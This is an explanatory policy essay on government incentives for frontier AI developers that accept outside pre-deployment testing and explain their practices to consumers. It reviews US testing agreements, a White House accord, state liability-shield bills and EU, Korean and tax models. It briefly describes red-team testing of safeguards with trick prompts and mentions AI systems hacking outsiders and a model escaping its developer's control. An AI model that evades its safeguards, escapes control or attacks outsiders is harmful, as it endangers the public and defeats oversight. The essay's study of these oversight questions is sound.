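# Government incentives for companies that join voluntary AI safety testing and explain their AI practices to consumers

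## The proposal and the testing programmes it would build on

Under one proposal for making artificial intelligence safer, governments would offer incentives only to AI companies that meet two conditions. A company would let outsiders test its models before release, and it would tell consumers in plain terms how its AI works and how the company uses it. No law would require companies to take part. The incentives could include protection from lawsuits, tax credits, preference in public contracts, lighter supervision and public recognition.

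The proposal applies to companies that build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capabilities. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, has made a similar proposal. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) argues that American policymakers should reward safety work because they are currently reluctant to mandate it. Arbel's rewards would go to safety research, certified systems and published safety techniques. The proposal discussed here adds a condition that Arbel's lacks, which is that companies explain AI to ordinary users.

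The two conditions serve different audiences. Testing informs officials and specialists, who may keep what they learn secret. Consumer-facing transparency means explaining to the people who use a company's AI how the company builds, tests and uses it. A company could easily let government testers examine a model without publishing anything, or publish a clear web page without allowing any testing.

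The consumer condition has an American precedent. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), companies acknowledged that users should understand the known capabilities and limits of the AI they use. They promised to publish a report with every significant new model, covering safety evaluations, limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Companies now do this mostly through system cards, which they publish with a model to describe its abilities, limits and safety tests. These cards are public but better suited to engineers than to consumers. The 2023 text also lets companies withhold findings on dangerous capabilities that they cannot responsibly publish. The two conditions conflict here, because companies have the best reason to withhold the most alarming test results.

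### What happens in a pre-deployment test

Pre-deployment testing means testing a model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards before its release. The tester can be a government body or a private third-party evaluator, an outside firm or non-profit that tests or audits. In the United States the main government tester sits in the Commerce Department, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration set it up as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, and in autumn 2026, after President Trump told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, as ExecutiveGov spells it out. (The new abbreviation is CAISSI; "CAISI" below covers both.)

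Testers try to find out what a model can do in a dangerous field by setting it tasks, such as finding an exploitable flaw in a piece of software, and comparing its results with those of earlier models or human specialists. They also test how hard its safeguards are to get past by attacking them with trick prompts, much as a malicious user would.

These jobs require different versions of the model. A released model usually declines dangerous requests, and testers can't learn from a refusal whether the model is able to do what was asked. Developers therefore frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's May 2026 release *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Some testing takes place in classified settings. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group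 of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

The company gives testers access to a model the public has not seen, sometimes in a form the public never will see, but it still decides whether to release the model. NIST's stated aims, which do not include vetoing releases, are to share information, prompt "voluntary product improvements" and give the government a clear view of AI capabilities and international competition.

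### How the American programme grew

The formal arrangements began on 29 August 2024, when the institute signed separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes access to each company's major new models before and after public release, joint research on evaluating and reducing risks, and feedback on possible safety improvements. The announced terms gave the companies no payment or legal protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier company.

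CAISI narrowed the second gap on 5 May 2026 with agreements covering Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. In the Axios article *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson said the older partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". The revisions brought them into line with the Commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The headline of the 2026 announcement mentioned national security, while the 2024 one mentioned safety.

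A month later the White House got involved directly. Models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could find and exploit serious software vulnerabilities on their own, and a law-firm analysis on Mondaq identifies them as the reason for the change of course. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could do three things:

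- ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model";
- give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early in order to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The order caps access at 30 days, down from the 90 days that officials had considered, and sets no minimum, so even a few days of access would fit its wording. The window closes when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does, although some press accounts describe it as 30 days before public release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. A developer cannot work out from public documents whether its own model qualifies and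 has to ask.

The order also specifies that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Agencies therefore cannot use that section to make approval compulsory, but the government keeps its other powers. The same month, it used one of them to put Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models under export controls, which effectively took them off the market, then worked with the company on security before they became available again (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). OpenAI worked closely with the government before launching GPT-5.6 in July, and Google gave the government early access to a cyber model.

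The framework was finished more or less on schedule but was not made public. On 3 August an official told CBS News that it was final but gave no details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The next day Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies went to Washington to go over it, and Forlini reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling". Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller laboratories were also unhappy. On 9 September a coalition asked Trump for the text in a letter posted on the website of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026).

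Keeping the terms secret is odd for a voluntary programme. Companies that have not joined cannot weigh the benefits against the costs, and consumers cannot learn anything from the fact that a company has joined.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) summarises the one-page text, which has four layers. Each company adopts internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats. An internal team makes sure the controls work, and an independent external auditor assesses them. An independent board committee receives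 the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

The Accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. Its auditors examine a company's controls over its model, while CAISI examines the model itself, so a company could have well-documented controls over a model whose abilities no outsider has measured. Microsoft has a CAISI agreement but did not sign the Accord, while Meta and Nvidia signed the Accord but were in neither round of CAISI agreements. None of the four layers includes a report to the public.

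The signatories first set dates on 3 December, at a meeting with the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing any work. The board committee has the softest deadline, as companies "will aim" to have it meet by 31 January, according to the White House statement carried by CNA (2026). The statement also describes the auditor's job as monitoring "model safety", which sounds broader than the task of checking controls set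 out in September. Whether auditors will run their own tests depends on contracts that companies have yet to sign or disclose.

### The British programme

Britain started its programme earlier, founding an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 around the international AI summit at Bletchley Park. It renamed the body the AI Security Institute in 2025. Like its American counterpart, the institute began with no power to compel access and relied on companies agreeing to share their models. Haven (2024), in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, treated the British arrangement of 2023 as the nearest comparison for the first American agreements, and for that reason thought their effectiveness remained to be seen. The American institute planned from the start to work closely with the British one in giving OpenAI and Anthropic safety feedback. Two governments can therefore test the same unreleased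 model, and an American incentive might reward companies for access that Britain already gets without one.

### What a company gets for joining today

The current benefits of participating are modest. Under the June order, a participant gets protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, including rules on insider risk and on what officials may disclose. It also helps choose the trusted partners, which could be commercially useful because those partners are also early customers. The Congressional Research Service also lists closer security collaboration with defence and civilian agencies as a benefit. Under the CAISI agreements, a company also gets expert feedback, some of it based on classified knowledge that the company could not buy.

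But companies could face more probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of adversarial tests, according to the Congressional Research Service. Federal systems would also accumulate sensitive details about many companies' models, making them an attractive target for attackers. The protections are limited too, because the order contains the standard clause that it creates no right enforceable in court against the government. A company that thought officials had mishandled its secrets would have to sue under a contract or some other law.

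Companies probably join partly because they could face binding rules if voluntary action falls short. The Mondaq analysis argues that taking part may be close to compulsory in practice, because companies that refuse risk national security scrutiny and damage to their reputations. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, goes further and calls the arrangement the functional equivalent of a licensing regime, run without explicit authority from Congress. Anthropic's experience in June lends some support to that claim. If companies are taking part because they fear the consequences of refusing, adding a tax credit may change very little.

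Little of this work concerns consumers. The June order sorts models by cyber capability. The Congressional Research Service sees a continuing shift from AI safety, in the sense of building human values into models, towards security against threats such as cyberattacks. Government tests of whether a model can break into a power grid's computers were not meant to assess whether a chatbot gives sound advice about a prescription or a loan. A company would therefore mislead customers if it advertised its participation as a general mark of quality.

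### Voluntary first, a bridge, or binding rules now

People who follow these programmes disagree about what should come next because they hold different views on how much a government can know and how long it can wait.

The Trump administration favours trying voluntary measures first. The June order opens with a refusal to stifle innovation through "overly burdensome regulation", and in September Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The better argument for this view is that companies can try different ways of meeting a commitment and change them without waiting for a legislature. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, says companies need latitude to innovate in safety and security as well as in raw capability.

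Arbel wants rewards to be a step towards regulation. Legislators could support tax credits and procurement preferences without voting to restrict American companies. Arbel also argues that too little is known about which safety practices work. Scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability, so a better score may show only that the model is more capable, and a law written today could fix the wrong standard in place. Rewards would pay companies to find out what works. Practices that spread this way could then define "reasonable care", the standard courts use in negligence cases, and give later regulators something to cite. Arbel cites Volvo as a precedent, since it made three-point belts standard from 1959, nine years before American law required seat belts in new cars.

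Arbel also claims that such measures "foreclose nothing", which is the weakest step in the argument. A company with a government safety award can cite it when someone proposes a law, and a legislature that has paid for voluntary action may feel it has dealt with the problem. Voluntary measures can lead to legislation only if somebody still wants to legislate, so the Accord's remark that it "may make sense to codify these steps" means little without a date.

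Supporters of binding rules doubt that anyone should wait for them. Alex Pascal, executive director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, pointed to recent incidents in which companies' AI systems hacked outsiders, and expects the consequences to grow as models improve. A voluntary scheme leaves a gap whenever a major developer declines to join, and the company most likely to decline may be the one whose model most needs testing. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, have also pushed for government guardrails.

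Congress has several proposals for such rules, none of them law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. They took its core from a 269-page discussion draft released seven weeks earlier, the Great American AI Act, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. The U.S. House's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) concerns disasters, meaning single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, for instance when a model helps with a weapon or escapes its developer's control. The earlier draft paired a voluntary federal testing programme with a three-year override of state laws on model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of the organisation Fathom, backs the FRONTIER Act in a statement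 on Capitol Releases. He argues that fixed rules cannot keep pace with the technology, but that independent verifiers who compete for work and answer for results might. A separate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, would require evaluation of certain AI models before deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### Paying for what would have happened anyway

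The case for rewarding companies depends on whether the rewards change what they do. Suppose a health insurer offers a discount to customers who join a gym, and 100 people take it up. A year later they are fitter than the other customers, but 80 of them were already exercising every week before they joined. The fitness of those 80 is a selection effect, a difference between participants and others that existed before the scheme. Only the other 20 started exercising because of the discount. That change, beyond what people would have done anyway, is the scheme's additionality, and the insurer paid for five discounts to gain each new exerciser.

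Most AI companies might join testing programmes without a reward. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to government testing in 2024, though the announced terms included no tax credit or liability shield, and three more companies followed in 2026. Rugaber and colleagues observe that signatories of the Accord were already taking some of its steps or had promised to. A reward for participation alone would therefore go largely to companies that already participate. It could still change what companies do if it required more than they now give, such as a minimum period of access or publication of the results, or if it kept a company in the programme when a rival was about to launch first. A reward for explaining AI practices plainly to consumers could make more difference, since neither the CAISI agreements as announced nor the Accord calls for such explanations.

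## What laws and bills offer companies in return

American legislators have written more rewards for testing AI than for explaining AI practices to consumers, and the most common reward is protection in court. It costs the treasury nothing, and a company that fears a large judgment may value it highly. The forms of protection have similar names but very different effects, which are easiest to see by applying each one to the same lawsuit.

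### One lawsuit, several kinds of protection

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he can take a new painkiller with his blood-pressure tablets. The chatbot wrongly tells him he can, his kidneys fail, and he sues the developer for $2 million. An outside organisation had certified the model as safe for medical questions. Before trial, the man obtains company emails showing that an engineer warned of errors about drug combinations and a manager released the model anyway to meet a launch date.

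Under ordinary negligence law, the injured person has to show that the developer probably failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused his injury. The emails make his case strong. The developer can offer its certificate as evidence, and the jury weighs it against the emails.

Immunity blocks a claim entirely once the company meets the statute's conditions, even if the company was guilty of ordinary carelessness. A judge can dismiss the case early, possibly before the plaintiff sees the company's emails. Statutes usually make exceptions for worse conduct, such as recklessness or fraud.

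An affirmative defence lets a company avoid liability even if the injured person proves everything they allege. The company must prove a further fact, here that the model held a valid certificate at the time of the injury, but this is easy to prove. In practice, the result is close to immunity, but the company gets it later and at greater expense.

A rebuttable presumption is weaker. The court starts by assuming that the company took reasonable care, and the man has to produce evidence that it didn't. His emails might well be enough, and the suit would then continue much as it would have without the certificate. Somebody with the same injury and no emails would probably lose. The outcome also depends a lot on how much evidence the statute demands, and some presumptions are so hard to overcome that they work like immunity.

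### Texas and the faults a company finds for itself

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 2026, forbids a short list of practices, including building AI that is meant to encourage suicide or crime and using AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully. Only the state attorney general can sue under it. A company is not liable if it discovered its violation through testing (including adversarial testing by a "red team"), feedback from other people, or following state agencies' guidelines. Discovery through an internal review also counts if the company substantially complies with NIST's risk management framework for generative AI or another recognised framework.

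The company can do the testing itself and does not have to report or publish what it found. Nobody checks the testing or its results unless the attorney general sues. The defence does not require the company to fix the fault, but a separate rule gives every company 60 days after a warning to do so. A company that fixes the fault in that time, documents the fix and changes its policies cannot be sued over it.

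The act's apparent reward for testing is probably worth little. Most of the prohibitions apply only to deliberate conduct, and a company that sets out to build a chatbot that encourages self-harm already knows what it is doing without red-team testing. The attorney general cannot seek a civil penalty over a system that the company has not yet deployed, so testing before release already carried no risk of one. Penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have cured and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not, plus up to $40,000 a day if the violation continues. The smaller sums would matter little to a frontier developer. The act also presumes that everyone used reasonable care, whether or not they tested anything, so the presumption gives companies no reason to test.

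The man with kidney failure is unaffected, because the testing defence applies only to the attorney general's cases under the act.

### California's shrinking reward

California initially proposed a much larger reward than it ended up with. As first proposed in March 2025, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would have let developers ask private certifiers, approved by the attorney general, to certify that a model met standards of "heightened care". A certificate in force at the time of an injury would have given the defendant an affirmative defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, unless the defendant acted with intent.

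The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, called the bill's protection "near total immunity" and said it covered deployers as well as developers. In its example, a company buys certified software for a fleet of self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars kills a pedestrian, the family can recover nothing from the fleet operator or the developer, though the certifier might lose its approval. The analysis also warned that this protection would give companies a reason not to look for problems, since knowing about a danger might help prove intent.

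McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption of due care. The presumption covered only developers, and a plaintiff could overcome it with any admissible evidence that the court found contradicted it. The emails in the painkiller case would have had a good chance of doing so.

Even so, the bill stalled in 2025. That October, Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored it, told Axios it would return with a different type of legal protection (*Bill spotlight*). By July 2026 the proposal had become a state commission that would write two levels of voluntary standards, a minimum for compliance with California law and an advanced one for companies that go well beyond it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The commission proposal also failed.

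Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version of California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set up a process to designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risk. Companies do not have to hire an auditor. Those that do may pay market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The agency can develop procedures to suspend an auditor for conflicts of interest, misrepresentation or poor security. If somebody later sues, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

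A Californian court could probably have considered such an audit anyway. Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, objected to the first version on the grounds that judges already look at whether a defendant followed industry standards. The final wording may also hurt companies, because it applies whether or not the audit's result is favourable. A plaintiff could try to use a critical audit against the company that commissioned it, and a cautious legal department might see that as a reason to skip the audit.

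In *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, McNerney's office called the law the first of its kind in the nation. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. CIO Dive reported that Newsom also signed a companion bill, AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency. The two laws build the supply of auditors and leave the demand for audits mostly to the market. Building supply first may be the right order, because a state can't sensibly reward a certificate before competent auditors exist to issue it, and business groups quoted in the Assembly analysis called the existing field of AI auditing "virtually non-existent".

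The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet both opposed the March 2025 version, even though companies they represent stood to gain from its original shield. The Chamber complained that terms such as "heightened care" had no objective meaning, and both groups objected that certifiers would exclude industry expertise. Trade groups represent many firms besides frontier developers, so their opposition does not show what OpenAI or Google would have done. But it suggests that even near-immunity may not attract companies that cannot tell in advance how to qualify for it.

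### Ohio, Connecticut and Illinois

Ohio's HB 628 would create a strong presumption against liability. According to Maisva's *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis* (2026), the attorney general would license organisations to verify AI models by checking for particular risks. If a verified model then injured somebody through one of those risks, the court would presume that the defendant was not liable. To overcome this presumption, the injured person would need "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not". They would have to prove that the defendant acted recklessly or worse, misled the verifier, hid a newly found risk from it, or ignored its conditions or instructions, and that this conduct caused the injury.

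Ordinary carelessness is not on the list. In the painkiller case, emails showing a rushed launch would not be enough unless they showed recklessness. The man would have a better chance if he proved that the company never told its verifier about the engineer's warning. The bill's best idea is that a company keeps its protection only if it is candid with the people who test its model. Still, the bill's presumption is far closer to immunity than California's amended one was, even though they share a name. HB 628 went to the House technology committee in February 2026, the last action that BillTrack50 lists.

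Connecticut chose a smaller reward in HB 5222, an omnibus consumer bill that its legislature passed in May 2026. The University of Connecticut's *2026 Legislative Session Summary* (2026) lists it as Public Act 26-100. Section 47 sets up a pilot that runs from October 2027 to March 2031. The state's consumer protection commissioner can approve up to five verification organisations, each of which must define an acceptable level of risk and propose ways to measure it. According to the Connecticut General Assembly's (2026) analysis, a verified company can show its verification to the court when a private party sues over injury or property damage, but only if the harm falls within what the verifier checked. The company loses this right if it behaved recklessly, materially misrepresented facts to the verifier or failed to make a correction the verifier ordered. It can never use the verification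 against the attorney general or a state agency.

Fathom describes the benefits as a "trusted seal of approval" and evidentiary support in litigation. The seal may help companies more than the evidentiary support. If a court would have admitted proof of verification anyway, section 47 adds little, and its limits might even leave companies worse off. Connecticut's consumer protection department must evaluate the pilot with the University of Connecticut's policy institute by the end of 2028. The evaluation may cover how many companies took part, which would help show whether companies want the program. Virginia has only ordered a study of the idea.

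Illinois offers companies nothing in return for audits because its legislature decided to make them compulsory. SB 315, passed in May 2026, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a high-level summary of the findings. The governor signalled that he would sign it. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, according to the California Assembly committee. Since they support mandatory audits, they may not need immunity to agree to voluntary ones, although they may favor the bill partly because it also binds their competitors.

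### Immunity in exchange for documents

A federal bill would reward publication instead of testing. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* in June 2025. It would make a developer immune from civil liability for an AI product's errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor, lawyer or engineer, uses the product to serve a client.

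To qualify, the developer has to publish two documents before deployment and keep them up to date. One is a model card, which covers the sources of training data, how the company evaluated the model, how well it performed and where it falls short. The other is a model specification, which includes the hidden instructions the model receives before a user types anything, any guiding document the company used in training, and the instructions it gave to people who rated the model's answers. The developer may black out trade secrets unrelated to safety if it explains each redaction in writing. It also has to give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations and failure modes.

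No regulator or auditor reviews the model cards. A court would look at them only after somebody had been hurt, and would have to decide whether the company's card was at least as rigorous as those of its "industry peers". A card with little detail may therefore qualify if the rest of the industry's cards are no better.

A developer has 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a significant new way the product fails. If it misses the deadline, it loses immunity only for later harm that the missing update caused. The immunity does not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct, and it does not block claims of fraud or knowing misrepresentation. *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), from the office of Sen. Cynthia Lummis, denies that this is "blanket immunity" and stresses that professionals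 stay responsible for the advice they give.

In the painkiller case, the RISE Act would not protect the developer, because the man asked the chatbot himself. If his pharmacist had asked it and passed on the answer, the developer could be immune and the man would have to sue the pharmacist. Shifting liability to the pharmacist is defensible if the pharmacist could have spotted the mistake, but harder to defend if the model can answer questions about drug interactions far better than the person using it, which developers are working towards. The bill was still in committee in mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th)*.

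### The SAFETY Act as a template

The U.S. Congress has traded liability protection for government review before. After the September 2001 attacks, makers of security equipment worried that one failure in a terrorist attack could bankrupt them. The *Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002*, known as the SAFETY Act, lets the Secretary of Homeland Security designate technologies for protection. The criteria include prior government use or proven effectiveness, and an "extraordinarily large" potential liability to third parties.

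A company applies to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), whose experts review the product. DHS's *Benefits To Your Company* lists what a designated seller gets: 

- its liability for an act of terrorism cannot exceed the insurance that DHS requires it to carry;
- claims go only to federal court;
- courts cannot award punitive damages.

The protection typically lasts five years and is renewable. If DHS requires $50 million of insurance and victims prove losses of $200 million, the victims share $50 million.

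A second level, certification, adds the government contractor defence, which courts developed to protect companies that build equipment to government specifications. The statute, available on govinfo, creates a presumption that the defence applies, which a plaintiff can overcome only by showing fraud or wilful misconduct in what the seller told the Secretary during the review. As in Ohio's bill, protection depends on being honest with the reviewer. Certified technology also goes on an approved products list.

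The SAFETY Act has two features that the AI bills lack. First, it requires companies to carry insurance, so there is money for victims even though liability is capped. SB 813's first version and the RISE Act would have blocked claims without providing another way to compensate victims. Second, the Secretary of Homeland Security considers how likely a company is to withhold the technology without the protection, which tests whether the protection changes what companies do. Frontier developers would struggle to meet this test because they already deploy their models to hundreds of millions of people.

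The SAFETY Act is less useful as evidence that the trade works. Inside Government Contracts' *OSAI Issues Guidance on the Government Contractor Defense for Certified Anti-Terror Technologies* (2015) noted that no court had yet tested the Act's protections, thirteen years after Congress passed it. Those protections also apply only to acts of terrorism, which are rare and fairly recognisable. AI errors happen every day in all kinds of settings, so an AI version would need a much clearer limit on which harms it covers.

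### Who bears the loss

The main objection to all of these schemes is that they move the cost of an accident from the company that could have prevented it to the person it injured. The California Senate committee adds that they weaken the company's incentive to prevent accidents. A company that can be sued keeps looking for problems after release, whereas a certified company has "little economic reason" to do more than its certificate requires. Certifiers who compete for customers may also lower their standards. A coalition that included the Children's Advocacy Institute opposed the first version of SB 813 with an extreme example, in which a certified armed drone accidentally brings down a passenger aircraft and its developer owes nothing.

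Supporters reply that a verified product should injure fewer people. Freedman of Fathom told Axios that the aim was a system with "less risk than the industry standard", not one with no risk. They also argue that lawsuits are a poor way to set standards for a technology that changes every few months, since a case can take years and a jury considers only one accident. And the right to sue is less useful to a victim who cannot show why a model gave a particular answer.

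The case for protecting verified companies from lawsuits depends on whether the verifier's standards are stricter than the care companies would take for fear of being sued. Nobody knows yet, because no state has verified a model under such a law. Until there is evidence, the more cautious approach seems better, which is to protect companies only for the specific risk the verifier examined, as in Connecticut and Ohio, and to require insurance, as in the SAFETY Act. A presumption in the company's favor that ordinary evidence can overcome would also leave a case for plaintiffs who have contrary evidence, such as emails.

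### Lighter supervision

Regulators can offer companies more lenient treatment instead of protection from private lawsuits. The European Union does this through its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, and requires providers of the most powerful models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Signing the code is one accepted way to show compliance with the Act.

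Signatories to the code's safety chapter agree to bring in independent outside evaluators unless, for example, a model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. The European Commission's AI Office checks whether they comply. In return, the Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and focuses its oversight on whether they follow the code. It must also consider code commitments when it sets fines, which can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that breaks the commitments loses these advantages and still has to comply with the Act.

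Most of the big American developers signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Both are still bound by the AI Act and have to prove their compliance some other way for the parts they didn't sign, which probably means more questions from the AI Office. The reward for signing is modest, but it attracts companies because the alternative is closer supervision under a law with large fines, and American schemes mostly lack that alternative.

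The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly reduces fines for companies that find and report their own violations, under an audit policy last revised in 2000. A company that discovers a violation through a regular audit must report it within 21 days, generally correct it within 60, and take steps to prevent a repeat. The agency then waives the part of the fine that reflects the seriousness of the offence. It waives 75% of that part if the company meets every condition except having a systematic audit programme. Repeat offenders and companies that caused serious actual harm do not qualify.

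The agency can still collect whatever the company saved by breaking the rules. For example, a company that saved $300,000 by neglecting a filter would face a further $1 million for the seriousness of the breach. If it reports the breach properly, it pays at most $300,000, so it has a strong reason to come forward but does not profit from the violation.

Texas's testing defence does not require companies to report or repair the faults they find. An AI version of the environmental policy would require both, so the regulator would learn of faults it might never find alone. However, it would only work where a company has broken a rule. A frontier developer that discovers a dangerous ability in its own model has often broken no law, so it has no penalty to avoid by reporting it.

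Texas also offers a regulatory sandbox, where a company can test an AI system on a limited basis without the licences it would otherwise need. This helps start-ups in licensed fields such as medicine or finance, but does little for developers of general chatbots, who don't need a licence.

### Public contracts

Governments buy a great deal of software, and they can prefer suppliers that submit to testing. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, does this for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that can seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights. Public bodies that want to use such systems must give priority consideration to products that have undergone safety verification or an assessment of their effects on people's rights. The preference is aimed more at uses such as health care and lending than at frontier models, and a tested product can still lose to a cheaper one.

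Arbel proposes an American equivalent, an "AI Safety Charter". Companies that demonstrate leadership in safety would get priority in federal procurement, faster security clearances, simpler regulatory compliance and access to government datasets for safety research. Arbel cites Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon as proof that federal purchasing matters even to the leading laboratories.

The same dispute shows how unreliable the reward can be. In early 2026 the Pentagon insisted on being free to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

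Anthropic had by then accepted government testing for well over a year, but it still lost its contracts over an unrelated dispute. A company considering outside testing in the hope of federal sales has to allow for the possibility that officials will withdraw those sales for reasons unrelated to testing. Congress could make the preference for tested companies more secure by writing it into procurement law, with published criteria and a right of appeal. Officials who control large contracts would still have many other ways to favour one supplier, and a developer that depends on those contracts may hesitate to publish test results that embarrass the government.

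### Antitrust relief

AI companies have also sought relief from antitrust law, so that they can cooperate on safety without being accused of forming a cartel. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Sharing a method for detecting dangerous requests is unlikely to violate the act. An agreement not to release models until they pass a certain test is riskier, because it delays products and limits what customers can buy. A court might accept safety as a justification, but companies cannot count on that.

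In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum*, a 1940 case about oil prices, the Supreme Court held that government officials' knowledge or approval of an illegal arrangement does not excuse it unless Congress has given them the power to approve it. Companies that coordinate under a White House pledge such as the September Accord therefore still carry some antitrust risk.

Congress has given companies partial antitrust relief before. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, companies can notify the government of a joint research or production venture. Courts must weigh the venture's benefits against its harms instead of condemning it outright, and a plaintiff who wins can recover only actual losses, not the usual three times that amount. A 2004 law extended similar treatment to organizations that develop standards. Companies could probably use these laws now for joint work on evaluation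 methods, but almost certainly not for an agreement to hold back releases.

A full antitrust exemption would be a valuable but dangerous reward. The largest laboratories could agree on tests too expensive for smaller rivals, or use a safety pause to protect a profitable product from competition. Consumers would have trouble telling such a deal from a genuine precaution. A narrower waiver could cover only safety talks that a government official attends, require a public record of what the companies agreed, and expire after a few years. Unlike a tax credit, antitrust relief can make possible cooperation that would otherwise be legally risky, but it would help testing much more than consumers' understanding of AI.

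### Tax credits and recognition

Arbel and the tax expert Mirit Eyal propose tax credits for AI safety research. Their model is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a credit for testing treatments for rare diseases. Arbel argues that the companies already had money and that the credit changed where they spent additional funds. A safety credit could similarly influence a research director deciding whether to assign the next group of engineers to safety or to a more capable model.

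The cost of such a credit depends heavily on its base, the spending it applies to. Suppose a company spent $80 million on safety testing last year and spends $100 million this year, and the credit is 20%. If the credit applies to all of this year's spending, the government pays $20 million. If it applies only to the $20 million increase, the government pays $4 million.

Both credits give the company the same incentive to add testing, because each extra dollar of testing earns it 20 cents. The additional $16 million under the first version pays for a level of testing the company had already reached. If the credit caused the whole rise, the government paid a dollar for every new dollar of testing under the first version and 20 cents under the second. If the company would have spent $100 million anyway, neither version produced any new testing, but the second wasted $16 million less.

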